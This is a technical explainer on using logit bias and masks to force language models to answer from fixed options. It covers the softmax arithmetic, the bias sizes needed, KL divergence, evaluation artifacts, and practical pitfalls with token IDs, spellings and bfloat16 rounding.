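# Logit bias for forcing a language model to answer from fixed options, and the risks of over-constraining

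## How a language model picks a token, and why people restrict the choice

Logit bias is a constant that a user adds to a language model's score for a particular token (a word or piece of a word) before the software picks the next one. A large enough constant on the tokens "A" and "B" makes the model answer "A" or "B". Developers use this to turn a model that writes free text into a classifier. Researchers use logit bias and similar methods to score multiple-choice tests, to have one model grade another's work, and to survey models about values. Because the answer always arrives in the right format, it is easy to forget that the model might otherwise have written something else.

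### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and spaces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A model generates one token at a time and adds it to the text before computing the next.

Take the prompt "Should cities ban cars from their centres? A. Yes. B. No. Answer with one letter." After processing it, the model holds a list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*, which carries information from the whole prompt. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the next step. For each token *i* in the vocabulary the model has learned a vector *wᵢ* and a constant *bᵢ*, and it computes

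$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

The result *zᵢ* is the token's logit, a raw score that can be negative and means little except in comparison with the other tokens' scores. A logit bias is added to the sum in the same way as *bᵢ*, but the user sets it for each request, while *bᵢ* stays fixed after training.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

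*T* is the temperature, which is 1 for now. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so a token's probability depends on every other token's score as well as its own.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the tokens are four ways to start a reply to the question about cars: "A", "B", "It" (the start of "It depends on the city") and "I" (the start of "I can't take a side"). The exponentials of the logits are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125. Dividing each by the total gives "A" a probability of 0.637, "B" 0.202, "It" 0.142 and "I" 0.019. If a user wants only a letter, "A" and "B" are the tokens that count as an answer, called the permitted set. Their combined probability, here 0.839, is the permitted mass. The other 0.161 belongs to replies the user did not ask for.

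### Greedy choice, sampling and temperature

A separate procedure, the decoder, uses the probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it returns "A" every time. Sampling draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose range contains it. The reply starts with "A" if the number is below 0.637, "B" if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, "It" if it is between 0.839 and 0.981, and "I" if it is higher. Roughly one reply in seven would begin with "It".

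Temperature stretches or squeezes the gaps between logits before the draw. With the same four scores, the two letters and the permitted mass come out as follows:

| Temperature | "A" | "B" | Permitted mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.956 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.839 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.707 |

Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. As *T* falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Setting *T* = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts this setting usually uses greedy decoding instead. People sometimes lower the temperature hoping to keep a model to the listed options, but this works only if one of those options already has the highest logit. If "It" had ranked highest, a low temperature would have made the unwanted reply nearly certain.

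At any positive temperature, every token keeps some probability, however small, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Top-*k* sampling, by contrast, keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Restricting a model to "A" and "B" is similar, except that the user chooses which tokens to keep, regardless of how the model ranks them.

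### Why people want an answer from a short list

Free-text answers are hard to grade automatically. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token sequences, and a great many of them express the same answer. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under evaluation, a difficulty that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Multiple choice avoids this problem because a program can check one letter against an answer key.

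A program may be unable to parse a reply even when the reply is correct. Red Hat (2025) gives the example of a developer who wants "red", "blue" or "green" and gets "While I don't see color, I think green is a lovely option." Code that expects a single word can't use that reply. In benchmarks, evaluators mark an answer wrong if the model ignores the format of the worked examples it was shown, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models after their initial pass over text. The score then reflects both what the model knows and how well it follows a format. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) explains that it compares the logits of the option letters because free generation needs complicated parsing and may still yield an invalid output.

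A one-token answer also takes little compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one forward step of the model per candidate when the evaluator only scores candidate answers, and one per token when the model writes its answer, which usually takes far more steps. If the candidates are single letters, one step is enough to score them all, because it yields logits for the entire vocabulary.

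The model also gives each option a probability, so a developer can accept the confident answers automatically and pass the rest to a person. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe for programmers, sorts news headlines into four categories and reads off the log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra got 97.23% for "Art" and 1.39% for "Sports". In another example, a model judges whether an article about Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer certain questions. For two questions that the article only partly covers, the model answered "False" to one with 99.14% probability and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI cautions that a high probability shows certainty in a classification but does not show that the classification is correct.

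These advantages now matter less when testing the strongest models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how evaluators have adapted by letting the model write and then extracting the letter at the end. Scoring options by probability remains more common for models that have only had their initial training and have not yet learned to answer questions in a set format.

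### Asking, restricting and comparing

People describe several different procedures as "making the model choose from a list". One is to put an instruction in the prompt. OpenAI's headline prompt tells the model to return only the name of the category, and the prompt about cars asks for one letter. Such an instruction changes the hidden vector and therefore the logits, often by a lot, but it removes nothing from the vocabulary. In the toy example, the prompt included the instruction and the model still assigned a probability of 0.161 to other replies.

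Restricting the decoder, by contrast, acts only after the model has computed its logits. OpenAI's programming interface accepts a bias between −100 and 100 for each chosen token. The reference page *Class ChatCompletionCreateParams.LogitBias* explains that the service adds this value to the token's logit before sampling, and that the extremes should ban the token or make it the only one selected. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, takes a list of options directly and guarantees that the output is exactly one of them. The strictest restriction is a mask, which gives every token outside the permitted set a probability of zero. A forced answer is the answer the model gives when it can choose only from the permitted options.

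Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, written about six months into the GPT-3 beta, explains how the company set a bias of −100 on words that players of its text-adventure game *AI Dungeon* wanted kept out of their stories. In a demonstration about the capital of France, GPT-3 answered "France is a country" when the tokens it would have used to begin "Paris" were suppressed.

In the remaining procedure, the model generates no text. The evaluator feeds it the prompt followed by each option in turn, adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and takes the option with the highest total. Biderman and colleagues trace this method to the GPT-3 paper of 2020. When the options are single letters, the method reduces to a first-token readout, which compares the probabilities of the first token the model would produce. When the options are phrases, the raw total tends to favour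 short answers because every extra token adds another negative number. For models with public weights, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics with three options per question, therefore divides each total by the number of tokens. It asks closed models, whose logits the evaluators could not obtain, for an answer in text instead.

When people choose a model's answer by comparing probabilities, the result can depend on what they compare. Biderman and colleagues tested several models in two ways on the harder part of ARC, a set of mostly four-option exam questions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text and 81.3% when they listed the options and compared the letters. The older GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% with full text but 26.6% with letters, which is close to guessing. The letter format can therefore understate a weak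 model's ability, even though it brings out more of a stronger model's.

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how compressing the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model, to 4 bits changed its accuracy at telling correct answers from invented ones. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they compared the average log-probability per token of each answer's text. It rose by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, when they compared the sum instead, and fell by 13.6 points when they compared the answers' letters. The model and the 2,000 questions were the same throughout, so a researcher who had tried only one scoring rule could have reported that compression helped, did nothing or did serious harm.

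People confuse restricting the decoder with comparing the options' probabilities because both methods pick the same letter when the options are single letters. Greedy decoding under a mask picks the permitted token with the highest logit, which is also the one with the highest probability. Comparison also gives the probabilities themselves, but commercial services often withhold them. OpenAI's recipe can request at most the five most likely tokens at each position, so the probability of an option ranked sixth isn't visible. In a forum thread titled *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, someone advised a developer with this problem to suppress all the unwanted tokens with logit bias. Raising the few wanted tokens has the same effect with fewer entries, provided the service calculates the probabilities it reports after adding the bias. Logit bias, a tool for restricting the decoder,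 thus became a common way to compare options.

Written answers and probability comparisons can also give different results for the same model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had small models judge whether a response met a given criterion, and checked the verdicts against those of GPT-4o, a much larger model. On one of their two datasets, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached a weighted accuracy of 0.518 when it wrote its verdict and 0.766 when the researchers compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Part of that gap may come from formatting, since the researchers counted unparseable verdicts as invalid. After they trained the model on examples of verdicts, it scored 0.902 with written verdicts and 0.713 with the comparison, so neither method is the safer default for every model.

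### What "the model's actual preference" can mean

People often use a forced answer as a proxy for something else, such as what the model prefers, believes or would do. They need to define that in measurable terms before they can check whether the proxy is accurate.

The most direct meaning is the answer the model generates when it writes freely. That answer can include "it depends" or a refusal. It also brings back the parsing problems, and it can vary between runs when tokens are sampled.

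A second meaning is the relative probability of the options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give it a formal basis. They offer models pairs of investment portfolios, require a one-token reply, and show that softmax sampling is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest value of

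$$U_i = u_i + T\,\varepsilon_i$$

where *uᵢ* is the option's utility and *εᵢ* is random noise from a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel). In a language model *uᵢ* is simply the logit, so the gap between two logits measures the strength of the preference. For "A" and "B" in the question about cars the gap is 1.15, which at *T* = 1 means odds of about 3.2 to 1. The gap would be just the same if the two letters together held a thousandth of the probability and "It depends" held nearly all the rest. Buchanan and Foster keep track of this with a "completeness index", which is the permitted mass under another name.

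Others reserve the word preference for what a model chooses consistently across wordings and orderings. This is a stricter test, because every prompt produces a logit gap, even when the model has no stable preference. Buchanan and Foster's models did well on parts of this test, ranking portfolios consistently and hardly ever choosing one that was plainly worse. But moving an option within the menu could change the value a model assigned to it, and adding a clearly inferior third portfolio could change the strength of preference between the first two. When a model was nearly indifferent, these shifts were enough to change its choice.

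Papers use the economists' term "revealed preferences" differently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses it for the pattern of a model's decisions in concrete situations, and uses "stated preferences" for the principles a model gives in reply to general questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applies a stricter standard and requires each of its twenty models to carry out the task it picks. Buchanan and Foster also call their one-token replies revealed preferences, though the replies have no consequences for the model or for anyone's money. By the stricter standard, those replies are closer to statements. What the model was free to answer and what followed from the answer matter more than the label.

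These meanings can lead to different answers to a single question. A model might write "It depends", favour "A" over "B" by three to one, and switch to "B" when the options swap places. Its first token may not match the text that would have followed. The same problem arises when researchers compare whole rankings of values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found across 24 models that the agreement between stated and revealed preferences depended heavily on whether the models could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" or had to pick a side.

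## What adding a constant does to the probabilities

Suppose a model rarely answers the question about cars with a bare letter. Its first token is "I" with probability 0.60, "The" with 0.25, "It" with 0.13, "A" with 0.015 and "B" with 0.005. For simplicity, these five tokens are the whole vocabulary. The permitted set is "A" and "B", so the permitted mass, α, is 0.02. To get a letter, a developer adds the same constant *b* to the logits of "A" and "B" and leaves the other three unchanged.

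### How the permitted set gains probability

Since exp(*zᵢ* + *b*) is *e*ᵇ times exp(*zᵢ*), adding *b* to a token's logit multiplies its weight in the softmax by *e*ᵇ. At a temperature of 1 the original probabilities can stand in for the weights, because they differ from the exponentials only by a common factor. Each permitted token goes from *pᵢ* to *pᵢe*ᵇ, every other token stays at *pᵢ*, and the weights now add up to α*e*ᵇ + 1 − α. Dividing by this total turns them back into probabilities, so the permitted set's share is

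$$\frac{\alpha e^b}{\alpha e^b + 1 - \alpha}$$

For *b* = 5, adding the bias multiplies a token's weight by *e*⁵, or about 148.4. The weight of "A" rises from 0.015 to 2.226 and that of "B" from 0.005 to 0.742, while the other three tokens keep their combined weight of 0.98. Dividing each weight by the new total, 3.948, gives the probabilities in the third row below. The probability of "I" falls from 0.60 to 0.152, although its logit is unchanged, because the probabilities have to sum to one.

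| Bias *b* | "A" | "B" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.869 |
| 5 | 0.564 | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| 8.5 | 0.743 | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.250 | about 10⁻⁴² |

Research on watermarks uses the same formula. A watermarking program picks a pseudo-random "green list" of tokens at each step and adds a constant to their logits, so that someone with the key can later detect an unusually high number of green tokens in a text. In *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) prove the formula for the green list's share of the probability. They also check a simplified version, which replaces the green list's changing probability mass with a single average, against text from GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, three older families of open models. A linear fit between the predicted and observed rates of green tokens still had an R² of at least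 0.98 in every setting.

The rule is easier to remember in terms of odds, which the bias multiplies by *e*ᵇ. Before the bias, the odds of a letter against anything else are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49. With *b* = 5, they become 148.4 to 49, about 3 to 1. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models follow hints, proves the rule for a shift towards a single target answer, where the logarithm of the target's odds rises by exactly the size of the shift.

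This is why the same bias can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another. On its help page, OpenAI uses a bias of 5 to encourage the word "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup, and warns that the effect depends on the model and the prompt. That bias would raise the word's probability from 1% to 60%, but from 0.01% to only 1.5%.

### Why the odds between "A" and "B" stay the same

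"A" is three times as likely as "B" in every row of the table, as it was at the start. The bias multiplies both weights by *e*ᵇ, and both are then divided by the same total, so the factor and the total cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. Ratios among the tokens without a bias also stay the same, so "I" remains 2.4 times as likely as "The". *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) makes the same point about green lists, where a watermark multiplies the probabilities of all the listed tokens by one factor and those of all the unlisted tokens by another.

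The cancellation needs equal biases. If "A" gets *b*₁ and "B" gets *b*₂, then

$$\frac{q_A}{q_B} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}\, e^{\,b_1 - b_2}$$

where *q* stands for the new probabilities. Biases of 5 and 6 would cut the lead of "A" from 3 to 1 down to 1.1 to 1, and biases of 5 and 7 would put "B" ahead by about 2.5 to 1. Only the difference between the biases matters here, so 99 and 100 distort the choice exactly as much as 5 and 6 do. A developer who raises one option a little more "to be safe" has changed the answer.

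Some methods change the odds between tokens on purpose. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives each variant of a model a random bias for every token in the vocabulary. The biases stay the same at every step and for every prompt, so each one multiplies its token's probability by a fixed factor before rescaling. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead learn the biases from the model's successes and failures, which improves its results on mathematics and reasoning tests without changing its weights. Both methods rely on giving tokens different biases, which can change which token the model prefers, while adding the same bias to "A" and "B" leaves its preference between them unchanged.

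Raising the letters' logits by *b* also has the same effect as lowering all the others by *b*. The two sets of logits differ by *b* on every token, and adding a constant to the whole vocabulary multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax. In the example, adding 5 to two logits gives the same probabilities as subtracting 5 from the other three. Doing both is equivalent to a bias of 10. Chen and Gong (2026) point out in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that this equality is exact only in ideal arithmetic. Computers round the sums, and the rounding can decide between two tokens whose biased scores are nearly tied.

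Leaving an option out of the permitted set is different from leaving it out of the prompt. Suppose the prompt offers "A", "B" and "C", but the developer permits only "A" and "B". The model has already computed its logits with "C" in the prompt, so the restriction doesn't change the odds between "A" and "B". Deleting "C" from the prompt makes the model compute new logits, which can change those odds however carefully the developer sets the bias. Buchanan and Foster found that the odds between existing options changed when they added an inferior portfolio to the menu.

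### How large the bias has to be

To give the permitted set a chosen share *s*, the bias has to carry the odds from α/(1 − α) to *s*/(1 − *s*). Taking logarithms gives

$$b = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

*Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) derives an equivalent expression for the bias that raises a green list's share by a given amount. For a share of 99%, the formula becomes ln(99(1 − α)/α), where α is the letters' combined probability before the bias is added. The model in the example needs a bias of about 8.5. If α were one millionth, it would need about 18.4. Each further tenfold drop in α adds only about 2.3 (ln 10), so even very unlikely letters don't need a very large bias. A bias of 100 falls short of a 99% share only if α is below about 4 × 10⁻⁴².

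A moderate bias is risky because α varies from prompt to prompt. A developer who settles on a bias of 8.5 after testing prompts like this one will get a letter 99% of the time on those prompts. On a prompt where α is one millionth, the same bias produces a letter about once in 200 tries.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a limit that holds for any α. At temperature 1, if the largest and smallest logit shifts differ by *b*, the shifts can move at most tanh(*b*/4) of the total probability from some tokens to others. A bias of 1 can therefore move no more than 24 percentage points. This fits the advice in OpenAI's documentation page *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias* that values between −1 and 1 should make a token somewhat more or less likely. A bias of 5 can move up to 85 points, and it moves the most when α is about 0.08.

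*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) compares a "hard" rule, which prohibits every token outside a chosen "green list", with a "soft" one, which adds a finite constant to the logits of the tokens on the list. Under the soft rule, a token with a probability close to 1 keeps the highest logit even if it is not on the list. This is useful in a watermark because it rarely spoils a sentence in which only one word will do. When the same kind of bias is used to force an answer, it fails on the prompts where the model gives some other token the strongest preference. Those failures are inconvenient when a program expects a letter, but the developer can learn from them that the letter was a poor fit.

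### The mask, and two models it makes identical

As *b* grows, the 1 − α in the denominator becomes negligible next to α*e*ᵇ, so the permitted share approaches 1 and each permitted token's probability approaches *pᵢ*/α. In the example, "A" approaches 0.015/0.02 = 0.75 and "B" approaches 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. A mask gives these same probabilities. vLLM applies a mask by setting the unwanted logits to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. It adds any logit bias afterwards, so no bias can restore a masked token.

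Dividing by α is the ordinary rule for a conditional probability. The mask gives the probability of "A" given that the first token is a letter, and a developer could get the same result without a constraint by drawing first tokens until one is a letter. With α = 0.02 that would take 50 draws on average, and with α = 0.000001 it would take a million. *GenoTrace* (2026), a paper on watermarking models of genetic sequences, proves the same limit for a growing bias. It also shows that when unequal biases grow in proportion, only the tokens with the largest bias keep any probability in the limit. Biases of 100 on "A" and 90 on "B" come close to this, because they multiply the odds of "A" against "B" by about 22,000.

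Now consider a second model that answers the question with a bare letter every time, "A" with probability 0.75 and "B" with 0.25. Its permitted mass is 1. A mask changes nothing, because there is nothing to remove:

| | Free: "A" | Free: "B" | Free: other | Forced: "A" | Forced: "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

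Someone who sees only the forced answers cannot tell the models apart, even with a million samples or the exact probability of each letter, because any α between 0 and 1 would produce the same 0.75 and 0.25. A report that "the model chose A with 75% confidence" would be true of the second model's behaviour without the bias, but the first model would have started its reply with "A" only three times in 200.

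With a bias of 5, the first model produces letters in 75% of samples and the second in all of them, so the difference between the models is still visible. Solving the formula for α with a share of 0.752 gives 0.02, so with enough samples a developer could estimate the permitted mass even on a service that doesn't return probabilities. A bias of 100 removes the unwanted replies but also makes this estimate impossible.

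### Temperature and greedy choice

So far the temperature has been 1. If the software adds the bias first and divides by the temperature afterwards, as vLLM does, it divides the bias too. A token's weight becomes

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{z_i + b}{T}\right) \propto p_i^{1/T}\, e^{b/T}$$

*DoubtLess* (2026), which shortens models' reasoning by shifting their logits, derives the same rule for its own shift. The temperature also raises the odds between "A" and "B" to the power 1/*T*, so that 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 at *T* = 0.5 and 1.7 to 1 at *T* = 2. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contrasts the two operations: equal shifts preserve the ratio between two tokens, while a change of temperature distorts every ratio except 1 to 1. A bias of 5 in the running example gives:

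| Temperature | Effective bias | "A" | "B" | Everything else | Bias needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.833 | 0.093 | 0.074 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.564 | 0.188 | 0.248 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.374 | 0.216 | 0.410 | 13.5 |

A bias of 100 keeps the other tokens out at all three temperatures, but the split between the letters still changes, from 0.90 and 0.10 at *T* = 0.5 to 0.63 and 0.37 at *T* = 2. Temperature causes this change and would shift the odds between the letters by the same amount without any bias. The result also depends on whether the software adds the bias before or after dividing by the temperature. With a bias of 5 at *T* = 2, the letters get a combined 0.59 if the bias is added first, as in the table, and 0.95 if it is added after the division.

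Filters that run after a moderate bias can remove the probability left on other tokens. vLLM applies top-*k* sampling after the temperature. With *b* = 5, *T* = 1 and *k* = 2, the two most probable tokens are "A" and "B", so the filter discards the remaining probability of 0.248 and the result is the same as under a mask.

Under greedy decoding, the change is abrupt. Before any bias, the logit of "I" leads that of "A" by ln(0.60/0.015), or 3.69. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* proves that the greedy choice can't change while the top token's lead exceeds the range of the shift. With a bias of 3.6, the model therefore still writes "I" every time. With a bias of 3.7, it writes "A" every time, although the letters together hold only 45% of the probability and "A" alone holds 34%.

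If the model favours "A", adding the same bias to both letters never makes "B" the greedy answer. Greedy decoding hides both the odds between the letters and the total probability the model gave them before the bias. A model that favoured "A" by 51 to 49 would give the same forced answer as one that favoured it by 99 to 1.

### Measuring how much a mask changes

The usual measure of the change from one probability distribution to another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For the model's own distribution *p* and a constrained distribution *q*, it is

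$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The sum runs over the tokens that *q* can produce. Under a mask, *qᵢ* = *pᵢ*/α for each of them, so the ratio *qᵢ*/*pᵢ* is 1/α every time. An average of identical values is that value, and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The result depends only on the permitted mass, α, and not on the number of options, their wording or the odds between them. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call α the "feasible mass". They state this result for each step of constrained decoding and show that the values for successive steps add up.

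In the example, the divergence is ln 50, or 3.91, which is 5.6 bits in base 2. Each halving of α adds one bit. Masking would produce a divergence of a quarter of a bit for the last section's model, which has α = 0.839, and about 20 bits for a model with α = 0.000001.

KL can be read as a measure of evidence. Suppose an observer sees the letter "A" and wonders whether a mask was on. The masked model produces "A" 50 times as often as the free one, so seeing "A" multiplies the odds that a mask was on by 50. Seeing "B" does the same. KL is the average logarithm of that factor. It also equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the free model would answer with a letter at all.

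The opposite direction, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), is infinite for every mask because the free model can produce tokens that the masked model never will, so it is no use for distinguishing a mild constraint from a severe one.

A finite bias changes the distribution less than a mask does. Wang and colleagues give a formula for its divergence and prove that it rises steadily with *b* towards the ceiling of ln(1/α). In the example it is 0.14 at *b* = 2, 2.39 at *b* = 5 and 3.82 at *b* = 8.5. The divergence is already close to the ceiling when the letters have a 99% share, so choosing a bias of 8.5 over 100 reduces it only slightly.

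### The smallest change that satisfies the constraint

A developer could force a letter in other ways, for instance by ignoring the model and tossing a coin. Let *r* be any distribution that produces only permitted tokens, and let *q* be the masked one. Since *pᵢ* = α*qᵢ* for every permitted token,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_i r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{\alpha q_i} = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

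KL(*r* ‖ *q*) is never negative, and is zero only when *r* and *q* are the same. Every way of guaranteeing a letter therefore diverges from the model's distribution by at least ln(1/α), and only the mask achieves this minimum. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, sets out this derivation and calls the mask a projection, by analogy with finding the nearest point on a surface. In the example, the divergence is 3.91 for the mask, 4.06 for the coin toss, 4.20 for always answering "A", and 5.30 for always answering "B". Greedy decoding under a mask always answers "A", so it moves further from the model's distribution than sampling under the same mask.

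*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies a more general theorem that covers finite biases too. When every output must meet a condition, such as being about sports, the distribution nearest to the original is the original with the failing outputs removed and the rest rescaled. For a single token, this is a mask. When a set share of outputs must meet a condition, such as half of them mentioning a female character, the nearest distribution is usually the original multiplied by an exponential factor, which for a single token is a logit bias. If a developer wants the model to answer with one of the two letters exactly 99% of the time, adding a bias of about 8.5 to both changes the original distribution least.

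However, which change is smallest depends on the measure. Total variation distance measures how much probability moves between tokens. The mask and the coin toss both move 0.98, because both shift all the probability on "I", "The" and "It" to the letters. KL is higher for the coin toss because it also penalises changing the odds between "A" and "B". Neither measure depends on what the tokens mean. Moving probability from "The" to "A" counts the same whether "The" would have begun "The answer is A" or "The question is too vague".

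For that reason, a large divergence means that quality could have fallen a lot, but doesn't prove that it did. Le uses a standard inequality to show that a score between 0 and 1 can change on average by at most the square root of half the divergence. When α is below about 0.135, this limit exceeds 1, so it doesn't exclude any possible change. At a single step, the total variation distance gives a tighter limit of 1 − α. If the permitted mass α is 0.99, a mask can change the average score by at most 0.01, whatever the score measures. If α is 0.02, the limit is 0.98, so the average score might change greatly or hardly at all.

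The mask therefore didn't cause the first model's preference for "A" over "B". The model already favoured "A" by three to one, and the mask left that ratio unchanged. At a single step, the harm comes from discarding the 98% of probability on other replies and the record of how large that share was. Developers can keep that record in vLLM, which by default calculates the log-probabilities it reports from the original logits, before any mask or bias. They can convert the permitted tokens' log-probabilities to probabilities, add them up, and store the total, α, beside each forced answer.

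## Choosing the tokens and setting the bias in real systems

A developer who wants "A" or "B" from one of OpenAI's models can't name the letters directly. The `logit_bias` setting takes token IDs, the numbers that identify the entries in a model's vocabulary. For the question about cars, a complete request adds four settings to the prompt (the tokens themselves stand in for their IDs here):

```
logit_bias:             {"A": 100, " A": 100, "B": 100, " B": 100}
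max_completion_tokens:  1
logprobs:               true
top_logprobs:           20
```

The bias makes the answer letters more likely, both with and without a leading space. The token limit stops the model after one token, and the last two lines request log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, the maximum listed in OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*. Mistakes in these settings often produce a plausible letter instead of an error message.

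### Finding the token IDs

Token IDs differ between models, so the developer has to look them up with the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI recommends its Python library tiktoken for this. One of its functions returns the ID of a piece of text if the text is a single token and raises an error if it isn't. An ID copied from an example written for a different model may make an unrelated word more likely.

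The error matters because a logit bias acts on single tokens. Suppose the options are "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree", and the tokenizer splits them into "Strongly", " agree" and " disagree". Both options begin with the same token, so a one-token output is "Strongly" in either case. Raising the logits of all three tokens and allowing two tokens of output doesn't solve the problem, because the bias doesn't control their order. The model could write "Strongly Strongly" or " agree disagree".

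Biasing an option's tokens can cause problems even if no other option resembles it. OpenAI warns that biasing part of a word can affect other words containing the same token. If a tokenizer split "Neither" into "Ne" and "ither", a bias on "Ne" would also favour every other word whose first token is "Ne".

The usual remedy is to label the options in the prompt with letters or digits and permit only those labels, so that every option is one token long. But this changes the measurement. Biderman and colleagues got widely different scores for the same model and questions depending on whether they used letters or full answers. If the wording has to stay, a server that accepts whole phrases as options is a better tool than logit bias.

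### Covering the spellings

"Yes", " Yes" and "yes" are normally three tokens with three logits. A developer who permits only one of them discards the probability on the other two, which can change the answer. Suppose the options for the question about cars are "Yes" and "No", and the model's first token has these probabilities:

| Spelling | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised | 0.30 | 0.25 |
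| Capitalised, after a space | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Lower case | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Other replies account for the remaining 0.20. "Yes" gets 55% and "No" 45% if only the capitalised forms are permitted, but "No" gets 56% and "Yes" 44% if all six tokens are. Permitting three spellings of "Yes" and only one of "No" would make the error worse, giving "Yes" 58%.

Even when every spelling is permitted, greedy decoding still picks the capitalised "Yes", the most probable single token at 0.30, although the spellings of "No" have more probability in total. The developer has to add up the probabilities of each option's spellings before comparing the options. *RBCorr* (2026), a method for correcting models' biases towards particular responses, does this for "Yes" and "No", for digits and for the letters "A" to "D". It converts the log-probabilities of the versions with and without a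 leading space to probabilities, adds them, and takes the logarithm of the sum.

Adding spellings can also cause errors, because a first token doesn't always mean what the developer assumes. "A" could begin "A ban would hurt shops", and "No" could begin "No single policy suits every city". With a one-token limit, those replies look exactly like answers.

The same spelling variations make it hard to ban a word. OpenAI cautions that a word with a bias of −100 can still appear with different capitals or as a sequence of other tokens. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page kept the word "pot" out of a recipe by banning one token. The current example bans two, one with a leading space and one without.

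### How large a number to send

In June 2026, OpenAI's help page described 100, the highest value it accepts, as "exclusive selection" of a token. The current version, from December 2026, drops that phrase and says only that positive values make a token more likely, but the interface's reference page still says that the extremes should result in "a ban or exclusive selection". If two letters are both set to 100, the model will almost certainly choose one of them, but its own odds still decide which, so neither is selected exclusively.

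According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), OpenAI's interface accepted biases on at most 300 tokens per request in early 2024. That is a tiny fraction of any modern vocabulary, so users couldn't suppress all the other tokens instead.

Very large biases can also cause rounding errors. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. Suppose "A" has a logit of 1.2 and "B" a logit of 1.0, which favours "A" by 1.22 to 1. Adding 100 gives 101.2 and 101.0, but bfloat16 rounds both to 101.0, and the preference disappears. Rounding can also exaggerate a preference. With logits of 1.3 and 1.2, the sums round to 101.5 and 101.0, and odds of 1.1 to 1 grow to 1.6 to 1. In the previous section's example, "A" led by 3 to 1, and rounding would change that to either 2.7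 to 1 or 4.5 to 1, depending on the exact logits.

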